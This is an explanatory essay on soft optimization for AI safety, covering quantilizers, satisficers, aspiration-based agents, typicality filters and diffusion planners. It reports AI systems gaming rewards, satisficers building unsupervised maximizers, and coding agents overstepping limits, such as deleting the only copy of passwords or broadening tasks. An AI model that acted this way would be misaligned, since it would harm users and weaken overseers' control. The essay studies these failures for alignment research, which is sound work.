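They tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each scorer, they chose the number of samples, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked. The peak closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest scorer, compared with 0.803 for the square root of M. Exponential weighting gave almost the same results as best-of-n. The pattern also held when they randomly flipped a third of the labels, although the fit was a little looser.

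In quantilizer terms, K is log(1/q), so the limit suggests that q should not be much smaller than one over the number of relevant comparisons. A detector trained on 10,000 relevant judgements would then justify picking roughly the best plan in 10,000, but not the best in a billion. This guide is rough and probably optimistic, because the derivation assumes that true values are normally distributed and that answers missing from the data are average. An unfamiliar plan for the whole world could be far worse than average.

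### A larger target

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) gives a reason to want these rules. A maximizer needs a detector that is right everywhere, because it will find the detector's errors. A soft optimizer needs one that is right on average over ordinary plans. Many more detectors meet that standard, and engineers can check whether one does by testing it on held-out examples. Gillen hopes engineers could then give an AI a single task, such as running an experiment, without first describing everything people care about.

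He also proposes to calculate the strength of the search instead of guessing it. The simplest version uses a result that Taylor had already proved. Suppose that the detector overrates ordinary plans by k on average, counting plans that it underrates as zero. Under a quantilizer this average can grow by a factor of at most 1/q, so

average true value ≥ average score − k/q

The engineers would choose the q that makes the right-hand side largest. In the worked example, k is about 0.40, so the q with the best guarantee is roughly 0.4. It guarantees an average true value of 0.37, but the actual average would be 0.68. At q = 0.01 the guarantee is worthless, because k/q is 40 and the average score is under 4, yet the quantilizer achieves an average true value of 1.88. An engineer who relied on the guarantee alone would give up most of the available benefit.

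Gillen's own version replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible values, and limits how surprising the true values can be on average under that distribution. The AI then chooses the distribution of plans with the best worst case. This often produces a quantilizer, but sometimes the rule also discards the plans at the very top because their estimates are too unreliable. In the worked example, such a rule would discard the score of 75 and keep the 4. Gillen has tried it only on small artificial problems with an invented error limit, and calculated limits for real networks tend to be loose. One he cites limits a digit classifier's error to about 16%, when its estimated error is 1.8%.

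*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when guarantees like this one hold. Such guarantees require a limit on how far the score can underrate a plan. Without that limit, a few hugely underrated plans could make the detector look harmless on average even if it badly overrated others, and only imitation with no selection would have any guarantee. Counting underrated plans as zero, as k does above, avoids this problem, but the engineers would need to measure overrating separately.

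### Where the base distribution comes from

Turner and Baker thought that quantilizers left basic questions open, such as which base distribution to use and where to set the threshold. Gillen answers that the base distribution should imitate people, or at least consist of plans whose results people can evaluate, and that the detector's measured reliability should determine the threshold. He agrees that a uniform distribution over all possible plans would be hopeless, because useful plans would be so rare that q would have to be tiny.

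The guarantee protects only against things that people rarely do. If one ordinary human plan in 200 involves a lie that makes the outcome look better, a 1% quantilizer could lie about half the time. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or extremely bad expected results, since multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by 100 matters a great deal when people already risk one.

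The obvious source of plans for a brain-like AI is its own Thought Generator, but practice shifts the generator's proposals towards high scores. Once they resemble the top 1% of a beginner's proposals, a 1% quantilizer over them acts like a 0.01% quantilizer over the original distribution. In the worked example, 43% of that quantilizer's choices are false matches. The engineers would have to freeze the base distribution early or train a separate model of what people would plan. That model would need to be accurate about very rare plans, because the guarantee multiplies its estimate of their probability.

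A fixed sample of human plans would also become dated. It may contain few sensible plans for a whole civilization, because people have little experience of planning on that scale.

### Repeated choices

The factor of 1/q applies to each choice, and an AI makes many choices. If each choice has a 0.46% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match in 100 independent choices is about 37%. Drawing from the base distribution instead would give a chance of about 1%.

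The increase in likelihood compounds when a quantilizer chooses each step of a plan separately. With a 1% quantilizer and ten steps, a particular sequence can become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as it was among people's plans. Each step may look ordinary even though nobody would take all ten. To keep the overall factor at 100, each step would have to come from the top 63%, so the quantilizer would barely favor high-scoring steps.

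The alternative is to apply the quantilizer to whole plans. Gillen points out that the AI need not write out each plan in full. It can work out the distribution over complete plans and then draw one action at a time, with each draw depending on the actions before it, and the limit on the complete plan still holds. A commenter doubted that an AI could do this exactly, because distributions over plans seldom split neatly into steps. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that the calculation is feasible in principle for a decision process with a finite number of states. It gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so planning this way is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the real world has far too many states for such an algorithm to list.

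Even choosing among whole plans doesn't solve the problem for an AI that works for years. The risk accumulates with each plan it chooses, unless it treats all its work over those years as a single plan.

### What a soft maximum gives up

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the explicit reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In another, a car in a valley was supposed to reach a finishing line but was rewarded for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey collected recordings of people playing, kept those with the highest explicit reward, and trained a network to imitate them.

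The maximizers exploited the reward in all three games. The hopping robot, for example, leaned over and fell. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every game. Compared with plain imitation of all the recordings, a 1% quantilizer was substantially better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse at the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. A small q also leaves little training data, since 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is fewer than four. In a discussion of risk-averse AIs at Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

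More fundamentally, a quantilizer can't reliably find plans that are extremely rare in its base distribution. Suppose that one human plan in a billion would cure a certain disease. A 1% quantilizer would choose such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. It could choose one most of the time only if q were about one in a billion, and the guarantee would then not rule out any false match that people would produce equally often. The method therefore works best where good plans are much more common than false matches. This is plausible for running a clinic but much less clear for transforming the world, the kind of task for which people would most want a powerful planner.

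One of Gillen's commenters described how this tempts people to keep lowering q. Each small reduction brings a slightly better plan, and none appears dangerous until the AI has gone too far. In the worked example, lowering q from 1% to 0.1% raises the average true value from 1.88 to 2.28, but another tenfold reduction, to 0.01%, lowers it to 1.65. Gillen hopes people would be less inclined to adjust a q that came from a calculation, but agrees that they would be tempted to bypass the limit on the AI's ability.

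The AI could also bypass soft maximization by building a maximizer to do the work, since that is one good way to get a high score. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if its base distribution makes it very unlikely. But people now hand many tasks to AI agents, so a distribution that imitates people may no longer make it so unlikely. Gillen accepts that quantilizers are not always stable in this respect, and his best guess at a remedy is to also penalize plans that would give the AI much more power than expected.

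## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

Satisficing needs only one number, whereas a quantilizer needs a base distribution. The engineers decide what score is good enough, and the AI accepts any plan that reaches it. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s to describe how people and organizations make decisions. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) points out that satisficing is more than settling for a low-effort approximation to the best choice, because reaching the target changes what a satisficer does next.

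AI researchers use "satisficing" for several designs. Some keep a maximizing planner but cap its score. Others let the AI accept any plan that scores above a threshold. Byrnes suggests a version for thought assessors that combines several detectors, with diminishing returns or a minimum level for each.

### Filling a cauldron

In *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk at Stanford University, Yudkowsky used an example from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Suppose a robot with the same job scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Since 1 is the highest possible score, the robot seems to have no reason to keep pouring once the cauldron is full.

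But the robot can't be certain that the cauldron is full, so it maximizes its expected score, which equals the probability of success. Four buckets of water might raise that probability to 99.9%. Building more robots to refill the cauldron, in case a robot breaks down or somebody removes some water, could raise it to 99.99%. Nate Soares of MIRI similarly argued, in a 2017 talk published by the Future of Life Institute, that a broom with a 99.9% probability of success will still find uses for any spare resources.

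A cap on the flourishing detector has the same weakness. Suppose the engineers in the earlier worked example cap the score at 3.29, so that all higher scores count the same. If the planner could forecast every score exactly, about 10,000 of a million plans would tie for first place. But if its forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best ordinary plan, with a forecast score of 6.9, has a 99.98% chance of reaching the cap. The false match, with a forecast of 75, is practically certain to reach it, so the planner still chooses it.

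The cap does shrink the false match's lead over the best ordinary plan, from about 68 points to about 0.00004. A tiny penalty for using energy or materials could then put the ordinary plan ahead, but it would widen the lead if the false match used less of them.

### Accepting any plan above a threshold

An AI that accepts any plan above a threshold has no reason to improve on one that passes. If it requires a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron and four buckets of water provide that, it can stop there. But flooding the workshop also passes, and the threshold doesn't rank one passing plan above another. Yudkowsky points out that some other part of the search may then determine which plan the AI chooses. For example, the program that suggests plans might also be designed to save disk space. If the flood plan had a shorter description, the AI would flood the workshop.

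In the worked example, about 10,000 of a million plans score above 3.29, and about 46 of those are false matches. A planner that picks one of the 10,000 at random gets a false match 0.46% of the time, the same rate as the 1% quantilizer. Taking the first acceptable plan is equally safe if the planner draws plans at random from the base distribution, and it takes only about 100 draws on average.

Suppose the AI takes the cheapest acceptable plan. If cost were unrelated to whether a plan was a false match, the risk would still be 0.46%. But a computer game probably costs less to run than a town. If false matches cost two standard deviations less than ordinary plans on average, the cheapest of the 46 false matches would usually cost less than every ordinary plan, so the AI would usually choose a false match even though its detector and threshold hadn't changed.

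| How the AI chooses | Share of false matches | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| At random from plans scoring above 3.29 | 0.46% | 1.88 |
| At random from plans scoring 3.29 to 4 | 0.01% | 1.79 |
| At random from plans scoring above 5 | 18% | 2.21 |
| At random from plans scoring above 10 | almost 100% | 0.00 |
| The highest score above 3.29 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Adding a ceiling of 4 removes nearly all the false matches, because their scores are so widely spread that only about one of the hundred falls between 3.29 and 4. The ceiling lowers the average true value by less than 0.1. A ceiling works only if most false matches score far above good ordinary plans. When the game of The Sims scores 0.72 and the best future with real people scores 0.70, a ceiling of 0.71 would exclude the game, but the engineers couldn't know to set it there.

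If the threshold is too high, the AI ends up searching for false matches. Even among a million plans, almost certainly no ordinary plan will score 10. The AI would reject ordinary plans until it found a false match that scored 10, which would take about 27,000 plans on average. In the simple model of choice in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, exploration likewise never settles when the satisfaction level is too high. An AI that finds nothing acceptable after a modest search should therefore lower its threshold or ask for help, because searching longer makes a false match more likely.

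Turner and Baker were sceptical of thresholds for a related reason. They thought a plan chosen at random from all those passing a high threshold for diamonds might still tend to involve building a dangerous superintelligence. This is plausible if the AI chooses from every conceivable plan, but less so if it chooses from plans people would make. In that case, the engineers still need a base distribution.

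### Satisficers that build maximizers

An AI that can rewrite itself has another way to reach its threshold, as Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Let U be the quantity the AI is supposed to produce. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E(U, if there is an agent maximizing U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)

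A satisficer with a complicated strategy might therefore find it easier to turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer handle the strategy. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their programmers have very carefully ruled this out.

Several readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would also satisfy it, while staying as it is might not. One reader gave an example in which staying a satisficer falls short. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer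 she would refuse them and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance. Armstrong concluded from this that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximizer anyway. Another reader replied that when several strategies pass the threshold, the satisficer can still use its original rule to choose among them.

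Part of the disagreement came from two meanings of "satisficer". If x is the number of paperclips, an AI might maximize min(E[x], 9) or E[min(x, 9)]. An AI that maximizes the first would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. An AI that maximizes the second would reject this gamble and make 9 paperclips, but it would then keep trying to raise the probability that it had made 9, like the robot with the cauldron.

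One practical worry in the discussion was that an AI might build a separate maximizer to gather resources, then stop working itself and leave the maximizer running unsupervised. A more hopeful suggestion was that a satisficer might not try to take over the world, because people would resist that more than a modest request.

By 2015 Armstrong thought the main problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. Suppose an AI needs to make one paperclip and can do so by pressing a button. It would meet this target if it just pressed the button, but also if it first sent out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then pressed it.

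This describes the danger better than the claim that satisficers want to become maximizers. Except in cases like Sally's, the threshold permits building a maximizer but doesn't favour it. Suppose one plan in 1,000 in the worked example gives the job to a maximizer, and all such plans score above 3.29. About 1,000 of the 11,000 acceptable plans would then do this, so a random choice would select one 9% of the time. A rule that preferred plans requiring little further work from the AI could select one nearly every time.

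### Combining several detectors

Byrnes suggests giving a brain-like AI several assessors for safety, such as "this plan involves me being helpful" and "this plan does not involve deceiving anyone", and perhaps another for its task, such as designing a better solar panel. The engineers then have to combine the outputs into a single valence. Byrnes thinks adding them up is probably a bad idea, because a plan could score very badly on nearly all of them and make up for it with an enormous score on one.

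Suppose one plan scores 4 on helpfulness, honesty and solar panels, while another scores 0.01 on the first two and 1,000 on the third. Adding the scores gives 12 for the first plan and about 1,000 for the second. Adding their natural logarithms, which grow more slowly as the scores rise, gives 4.2 and −2.3, so the first plan wins. But if the second plan's solar score were a billion, its total would be 11.5 and it would win again. Diminishing returns can't exclude a sufficiently extreme score unless the returns eventually stop. A minimum score of 1 on every detector would exclude the second plan whatever its solar score.

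Requiring a minimum score on several detectors can help a great deal when the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose the engineers add four detectors to the worked example, each with errors of the same size as the first but independent of them. They keep the threshold of 3.29 on the first detector and require a score of at least 0 on each new one. About 8,000 of the 10,000 acceptable ordinary plans still pass. Each new detector rejects half of the false matches that reach it, so only about 3 of the 46 remain. A random choice among the passing plans then gives a false match 0.04% of the time instead of 0.46%.

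Armstrong's readers had raised a similar possibility. One suggested that an AI with targets for several things would not become a maximizer, since maximizing one could ruin its chances with another. Armstrong replied that several targets can always become one. If the AI needs E(U₁) above N₁ and E(U₂) above N₂, it can define

U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

and aim for an expected U₃ above 0. The reader accepted this but argued that U₃ is much harder to satisfy in a perverse way. The more of people's values the AI takes into account, the more likely it is that anything left out depends on something included.

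That is a good argument for several detectors, but it is weakest where they share a blind spot. If all five learned from the same videos of real people, perhaps none could tell a town from a simulation of one. Their errors would no longer be independent, and the four extra detectors might reject hardly any such false matches.

### Agents that aim for a range

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research works on agents that have no main score to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes an AI whose goal is an "aspiration set", a range of acceptable results measured in several ways at once. For example, someone might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. The AI must make the expected result fall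 within this range, and gets nothing extra for finding cheaper fruit.

With only one quantity to measure, the method works roughly like this:

1. For each possible action, the AI calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach afterwards.
2. It chooses an action freely. If the target lies outside that action's range, it moves the target for that branch to the nearest reachable value.
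3. It chooses a second action that misses on the other side and mixes the two so that the average is right.
4. It takes one of the actions at random, remembers the new target for that branch, and repeats the process from the next state.

Suppose the target is 10. The first action can lead to expected totals of 12 to 20, and the second to expected totals of 2 to 8. The AI sets a target of 12 after the first action and 8 after the second, then picks each action half the time, so its expected total is still 10.

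Dima and colleagues proved that this procedure always fulfils an aspiration achievable in the AI's model. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, so the calculation is practical for models small enough to list. The model must also have a finite number of states and never return to an earlier one. They tested only one part of the method numerically, on small random decision trees, so the results don't show how such an agent would behave in a realistic world.

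The free choice in step 2 lets the engineers add safety rules. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the result predictable, resemble what people would do, or avoid giving the AI the power to make the future highly disordered. They advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria, since that could bring back the original problem. Instead, they would combine the criteria and choose at random, giving safer actions better odds. They also think that choosing at random among adequate actions is a useful safety measure by itself, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

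Unlike an ordinary threshold, an aspiration can include an upper limit, which was very effective in the worked example. But the limit applies to the average score, so an AI that aims for an expected score of 3.6 could take a 4.8% chance of a false match that scores 75 and otherwise do something that scores 0. Preferring predictable results would rule out this gamble, but not a false match that reliably scored 3.6, because the AI still relies on its detector to measure the result.

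### Whether present agents stop at their targets

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether capping a reward prevents an agent from exploiting it. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It earned reward for finishing and for relieving three built-up needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The total reward from relieving needs could not exceed 0.75 per attempt. In some runs, the agent also had a button that relieved all three needs at once.

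Only 2 of 80 agents with the button learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the button behaved almost at random, even though the reward favoured finishing. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, while the best routes to the goal that Metoyer checked earned at least 1.46, even with the button available. In one setting, 3 of 20 agents learned the task with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and all 20 learned it with a penalty of 0.1. These were small agents tampering with their reward rather than searching for false matches, but the result shows that capping what an exploit can earn doesn't guarantee that training will produce the behaviour the reward favours.

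Language models can also overshoot a target when doing so clearly lowers their score. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, could keep quantities near a target for 100 steps. Each unit a model consumed earned 1 point, but whenever a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points per step for each unit of the difference. With one quantity to control, both models mostly succeeded. With two, they often handled both sensibly for a while and then kept increasing one of them.

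In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini consumed more and more of one resource until it was taking 325 units in a single step, which earned 325 points but incurred a penalty of about 110,000. It ended 10,978 units above a target of 100. In another test, two goals had diminishing returns, but Claude 3.5 Haiku spent nearly the whole run on one of them. Telling the models to balance the goals helped but didn't eliminate the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were partly repeating patterns in their own earlier actions. They report examples instead of failure rates, so readers can't tell how common such runs were.

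Later coding agents have trouble stopping for a different reason. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated developer ask each of five models ten times in a row to refactor code (tidy it without changing what it does). The 60 programs were already clean, and most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, but the models made edits in 2,546 of 3,000 turns. On the 50 shorter programs, they changed on average between 8 and 31 times the original amount of code before first leaving it alone. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on these programs, after about three turns, but it later resumed and changed nearly seven times the original amount.

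This is weak evidence of a drive to maximize code quality, because the developer made repeated requests. Jiang and colleagues attribute the edits to excessive compliance and describe their simulated user as semi-adversarial. But agents also exceed ordinary requests. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, the agent broadened a limited task in about 10% of the episodes in which it failed its user.

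*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks, gives the example of an agent that is asked to clean up a folder and also deletes the only copy of some passwords. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the coding assistant Claude Code did more than it should in 17.1% of runs when its instructions didn't state what it was allowed to do, and in none when they did. An AI given a "good enough" target may likewise need to be told explicitly what to leave alone.

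Coding agents can stop when they have clear evidence of success. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), agents wrote programs to play games such as StarCraft II. Agents stopped earlier if they had seen their program win reliably, though only after polishing it further. In seven of nine models, the last test before stopping usually reran an unchanged program, mostly on cases it had already played. This is a mild form of rechecking a goal that already seems to be met, and it takes little effort.

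## Typicality constraints: keeping plans close to what is ordinary

A typicality constraint rejects or penalizes plans unlike those in the base distribution, whatever their score. A quantilizer also needs a base distribution, but once a strange plan is among its top-ranked draws, the plan's strangeness no longer counts against it. Engineers could add a filter that blocks odd plans, or train the planner on ordinary plans so that it rarely proposes odd ones.

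### Signs of an edge case

Byrnes uses "edge case" for a situation so unlike the AI's training that its learned concepts and preferences break down. He is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could watch the AI's thoughts and notice when one of them is an edge case, even if nobody could tell what the thought was about. He suggests four signs:

- A thought assessor is unsure. If it predicts a range of values instead of a single number, the range becomes unusually wide.
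- The assessors diverge in new ways. For example, "this plan is helpful" and "nobody gets hurt" might normally rise and fall together, and then come apart.
- The AI is torn. Its reward prediction error, the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected, flips between positive and negative as it attends to different aspects of the same plan.
- The world model is confused. It settles into a state that it considers very improbable.

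The simplest response, which Byrnes calls conservatism, is to force a thought's valence negative whenever the program detects an edge case. The planner then drops that thought and proposes another.

An AI that found every plan too uncertain would do nothing. Byrnes considers this a fairly safe way to fail, unless the AI is in charge of something that needs urgent action, such as a burning aeroplane. An AI that froze only sometimes could still invent things, including safer AIs. But if it froze every time, he expects that its programmers would keep reducing the conservatism until it did something useful, and nobody would know whether the remaining caution was enough. Users of a quantilizer face a similar temptation to keep lowering q.

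It isn't obvious that any of the four signs would appear when the AI thought of replacing people with a modified game of The Sims. Computer games are familiar, so the world model need not be confused. In Byrnes's simplest design, only the flourishing detector affects valence, so no other motive would conflict with it. The second sign is probably the most likely to appear, because he also suggests adding 30,000 assessors, one for each word in the dictionary, that people would monitor but that wouldn't affect the AI's choices. A program could then detect that "flourishing" and "software" were both very active while "breathing" was not. To flag the plan, it would have to classify the combination as strange even though each part was ordinary.

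### High density is not typicality

Byrnes's fourth sign depends on the probability that a learned model assigns to a situation. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that filters based on such probabilities can fail badly. Blocking whatever has a low probability is an obvious approach, and engineers had long proposed it for image networks.

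Researchers trained Glow, a network that calculates the probability density of an image, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured density by the average number of bits the model needs to encode each colour value. Fewer bits mean higher density. New photographs of animals and vehicles needed 3.46 bits per value, while photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, needed only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which means the model typically gave a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of an animal or vehicle. A filter that blocked low-density images would therefore have blocked the animals and vehicles before the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model had the same fault. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave lower density to the animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

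A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), suggested that the most probable inputs may be quite unlike the ones a model normally produces. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times, the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But nobody will ever see it, because it is only one sequence, while an enormous number of sequences have about 600 heads. Those sequences make up the typical set, which contains nearly everything that happens.

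Images can behave similarly. The black image had the highest density of any image that the researchers gave to a model of clothing pictures, but the model never generated one. They therefore proposed a test that rejects inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs x₁ to x_M, the test checks whether

|−(1/M)·Σ log p(xₘ) − H| ≤ ε

Here −log p(x) is higher for inputs to which the model assigns lower probability, and H is its average over ordinary inputs, which they estimated from the training data. They set ε so that only about 1% of ordinary batches would fail the typicality constraint.

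With Glow trained on animals and vehicles, the test rejected 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten. But with a different model trained on pictures of clothing, it rejected only about 1% of batches of 25 letters, because the letters had about the same surprisal as clothes. The failure was worse with a model trained on celebrities' faces. The average surprisal of animals and vehicles was closer to the expected value than that of new faces, so no choice of ε could have reliably separated the two.

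The test would be less reliable with a planner, because a planner considers one thought at a time and the test is weakest on small batches. Nalisnick and colleagues also chose their strange images without regard to the test, whereas a planner would keep the high-scoring plans that passed it.

### When a search selects for plans that pass

To estimate how far such a search could get, suppose that in ordinary situations the world model's activity z consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of z then depends only on its length, which is close to √3,072, or about 55, in nearly all ordinary situations. Any z of about that length passes the typicality test.

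A linear detector with weights w gives ordinary situations an average score of 0, with a standard deviation of ‖w‖. Among situations of length 55, the highest-scoring one points in the same direction as w. It scores 55 standard deviations above average and still passes the test perfectly, because the test measures only how surprising the activity is in total, regardless of direction. Engineers could limit how far z may go in the direction of w, but this would be the same as capping the score, which is a form of satisficing.

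A better filter would examine much more than one number, but it would still be a learned function with errors of its own. Under conservatism, the planner maximizes

g(p) = f(p) if the alarm is silent, and −1 if it sounds

where f(p) is the detector's score for plan p. A plan that scores very highly and slips past the alarm is simply a false match for g. Practice could make such plans more common, because the Thought Generator would learn to avoid thoughts that set off the alarm and to return to those that scored well without setting it off.

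Suppose we add a filter to the earlier worked example, where one plan in 10,000 is a false match. The filter blocks 99% of false matches and no ordinary plans. The planner then chooses the highest-scoring plan that passes.

| Plans considered | False matches that pass | Chance that a false match wins | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.71 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 4% | 2.97 |
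| 1,000,000 | 1 | 34% | 2.28 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

The filter helps a lot at first, raising the peak average true value across all amounts of search from about 2.2 to 3.0. But searching 100 times as many plans cancels the benefit. The calculation also favors the filter, because it assumes that the filter's misses do not become more common with practice.

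The same filter helps much more when the planner doesn't maximize. For a 1% quantilizer, it cuts the share of false matches from 0.46% to about 0.005%, and the chance of at least one false match in 100 independent choices from 37% to about 0.5%.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Engineers might instead block bad plans one by one as they discover them. Yudkowsky objects that if people forbid an AI's best plan, its next choice will probably be the most similar plan that the ban doesn't cover, because its score still favours whatever made the forbidden plan attractive. He named this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. If the engineers forbid replacing people with computer games, for example, the AI might propose an animated film about happy people, or robots that act out village life.

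In the worked example without a filter, a planner that considers a million plans will find about 41 false matches that outscore the best ordinary plan. The top false match scores about 75. If people ban it, the planner will choose the next one, which scores about 64. People would have to ban all 41 before the planner chose an ordinary plan, or about 3,900 if it considered 100 million plans.

A typicality constraint avoids this by specifying what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. One of Byrnes's suggested assessors does this by checking whether a plan involves "doing things that an ethical human would plausibly do". He calls it a feeble attempt at the problem and doubts that it would be enough without other protections. Still, it would block the game, the film and the robots without anyone having to think of them first.

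The planner would then tend to choose plans at the limit of what is allowed. In the earlier example of a linear detector with weights (3, 4), suppose a filter permits only activity of length 10 or less. The planner will choose (6, 8), which is far less extreme than (60, 80) but lies at the edge of the labelled examples, where the filter and the detector are based on the least evidence.

### Planning by diffusion

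A planner trained on ordinary plans might seldom produce strange ones. The best-developed version of this idea comes from diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. Engineers gradually add noise to training images and train a network to remove it. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step it follows an estimate of ∇log p(x), the direction in which the image x becomes more probable.

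This produces an ordinary image but doesn't control its subject. Classifier guidance adds a second network that estimates p(y | x), the probability that the image belongs to a wanted category y. The combined direction is

∇log p(x) + γ·∇log p(y | x)

where γ is the strength of the guidance. As *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) explains, γ = 1 gives approximately the distribution of real images in category y, if both networks are accurate. Feature visualization, by contrast, has only hand-made regularizers in place of the first term.

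Engineers often set γ above 1 to make the category more obvious. Most now use classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's predictions with and without the category instead of using a separate classifier. Either way, the intended distribution is proportional to p(x)·p(y | x)^γ. This is the exponential weighting rule from the discussion of soft maxima, with log p(y | x) as the score and a temperature of 1/γ.

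Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, applied this method to plans. They wanted to avoid the usual problem that a planner searching a learned world model finds plans resembling adversarial examples. Their system, Diffuser, treats a whole plan as a table with one column for each moment, listing the state of the world and the action taken. It learns from recorded behaviour, and it plans as follows:

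1. Observe the current state and fill the table with random noise.
2. Remove a little noise from the whole table, and shift the result slightly in the direction that a separate reward model predicts will increase the total reward.
3. Reset the first column to the real current state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains, then carry out the first action and start again.

Diffuser aims to draw plans in proportion to p(τ)·exp(total reward), where p(τ) is the probability of a plan τ under the recorded behaviour. A plan therefore has to be both realistic and rewarding. Diffuser can also plan without a reward by filling in a plausible path between fixed first and final states, so there is no score to maximize.

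Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, and it could join parts of them into V-shaped paths because each denoising step only makes nearby moments consistent with one another. This lets it solve new problems, but a plan as a whole can be unlike anything in the recordings even when every piece of it is familiar. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) develops this kind of planner further.

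### The dispute over faces

An online argument about human faces centred on whether such a planner would escape edge instantiation. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts started it with *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, in the sense that an AI missing just one part of it, such as our dislike of boredom, might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever.

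Grace answered that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but networks trained on faces don't leave out noses. Nearly all the faces on a website of generated portraits looked normal, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thought people leave out whole components when they work from memory, as when a child draws a face or someone writes down human values. An AI that learned from many examples would make much smaller errors, which might do little harm.

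Nate Soares replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The portraits on the website come from a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to judge whether they look real. Soares's point was that we can infer little from the generator's faces about which image a learned face detector would score highest.

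The commenter cfoster0 thought this misunderstood how people use such networks. A generator makes each face from a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Setting them all to zero gives the point of highest density, and the resulting face looks ordinary. On this view, the most facelike face is a very average one.

However, the densest point depends on which numbers describe the image. If they are a face generator's inputs, the densest point may be a pleasant average face. For pixels, *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that diffusion models give the highest likelihood to blurry images. A search for images of somewhat lower density produced unnatural cartoons, which still had higher likelihoods than normal outputs, although the training data contained no cartoons. Similarly, *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports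 that another generative model gave very high likelihoods to sketches and artistic renditions, which were rare in its training data.

One of Soares's defenders objected that density was irrelevant. Someone who wants to write a very good essay is looking for the one that best satisfies a standard of quality, not the most probable one, which under a language model would be a single word or the same word repeated. The standard therefore has to remain reliable when someone tries hard to satisfy it. Learning such a standard is much harder than learning what typical essays look like.

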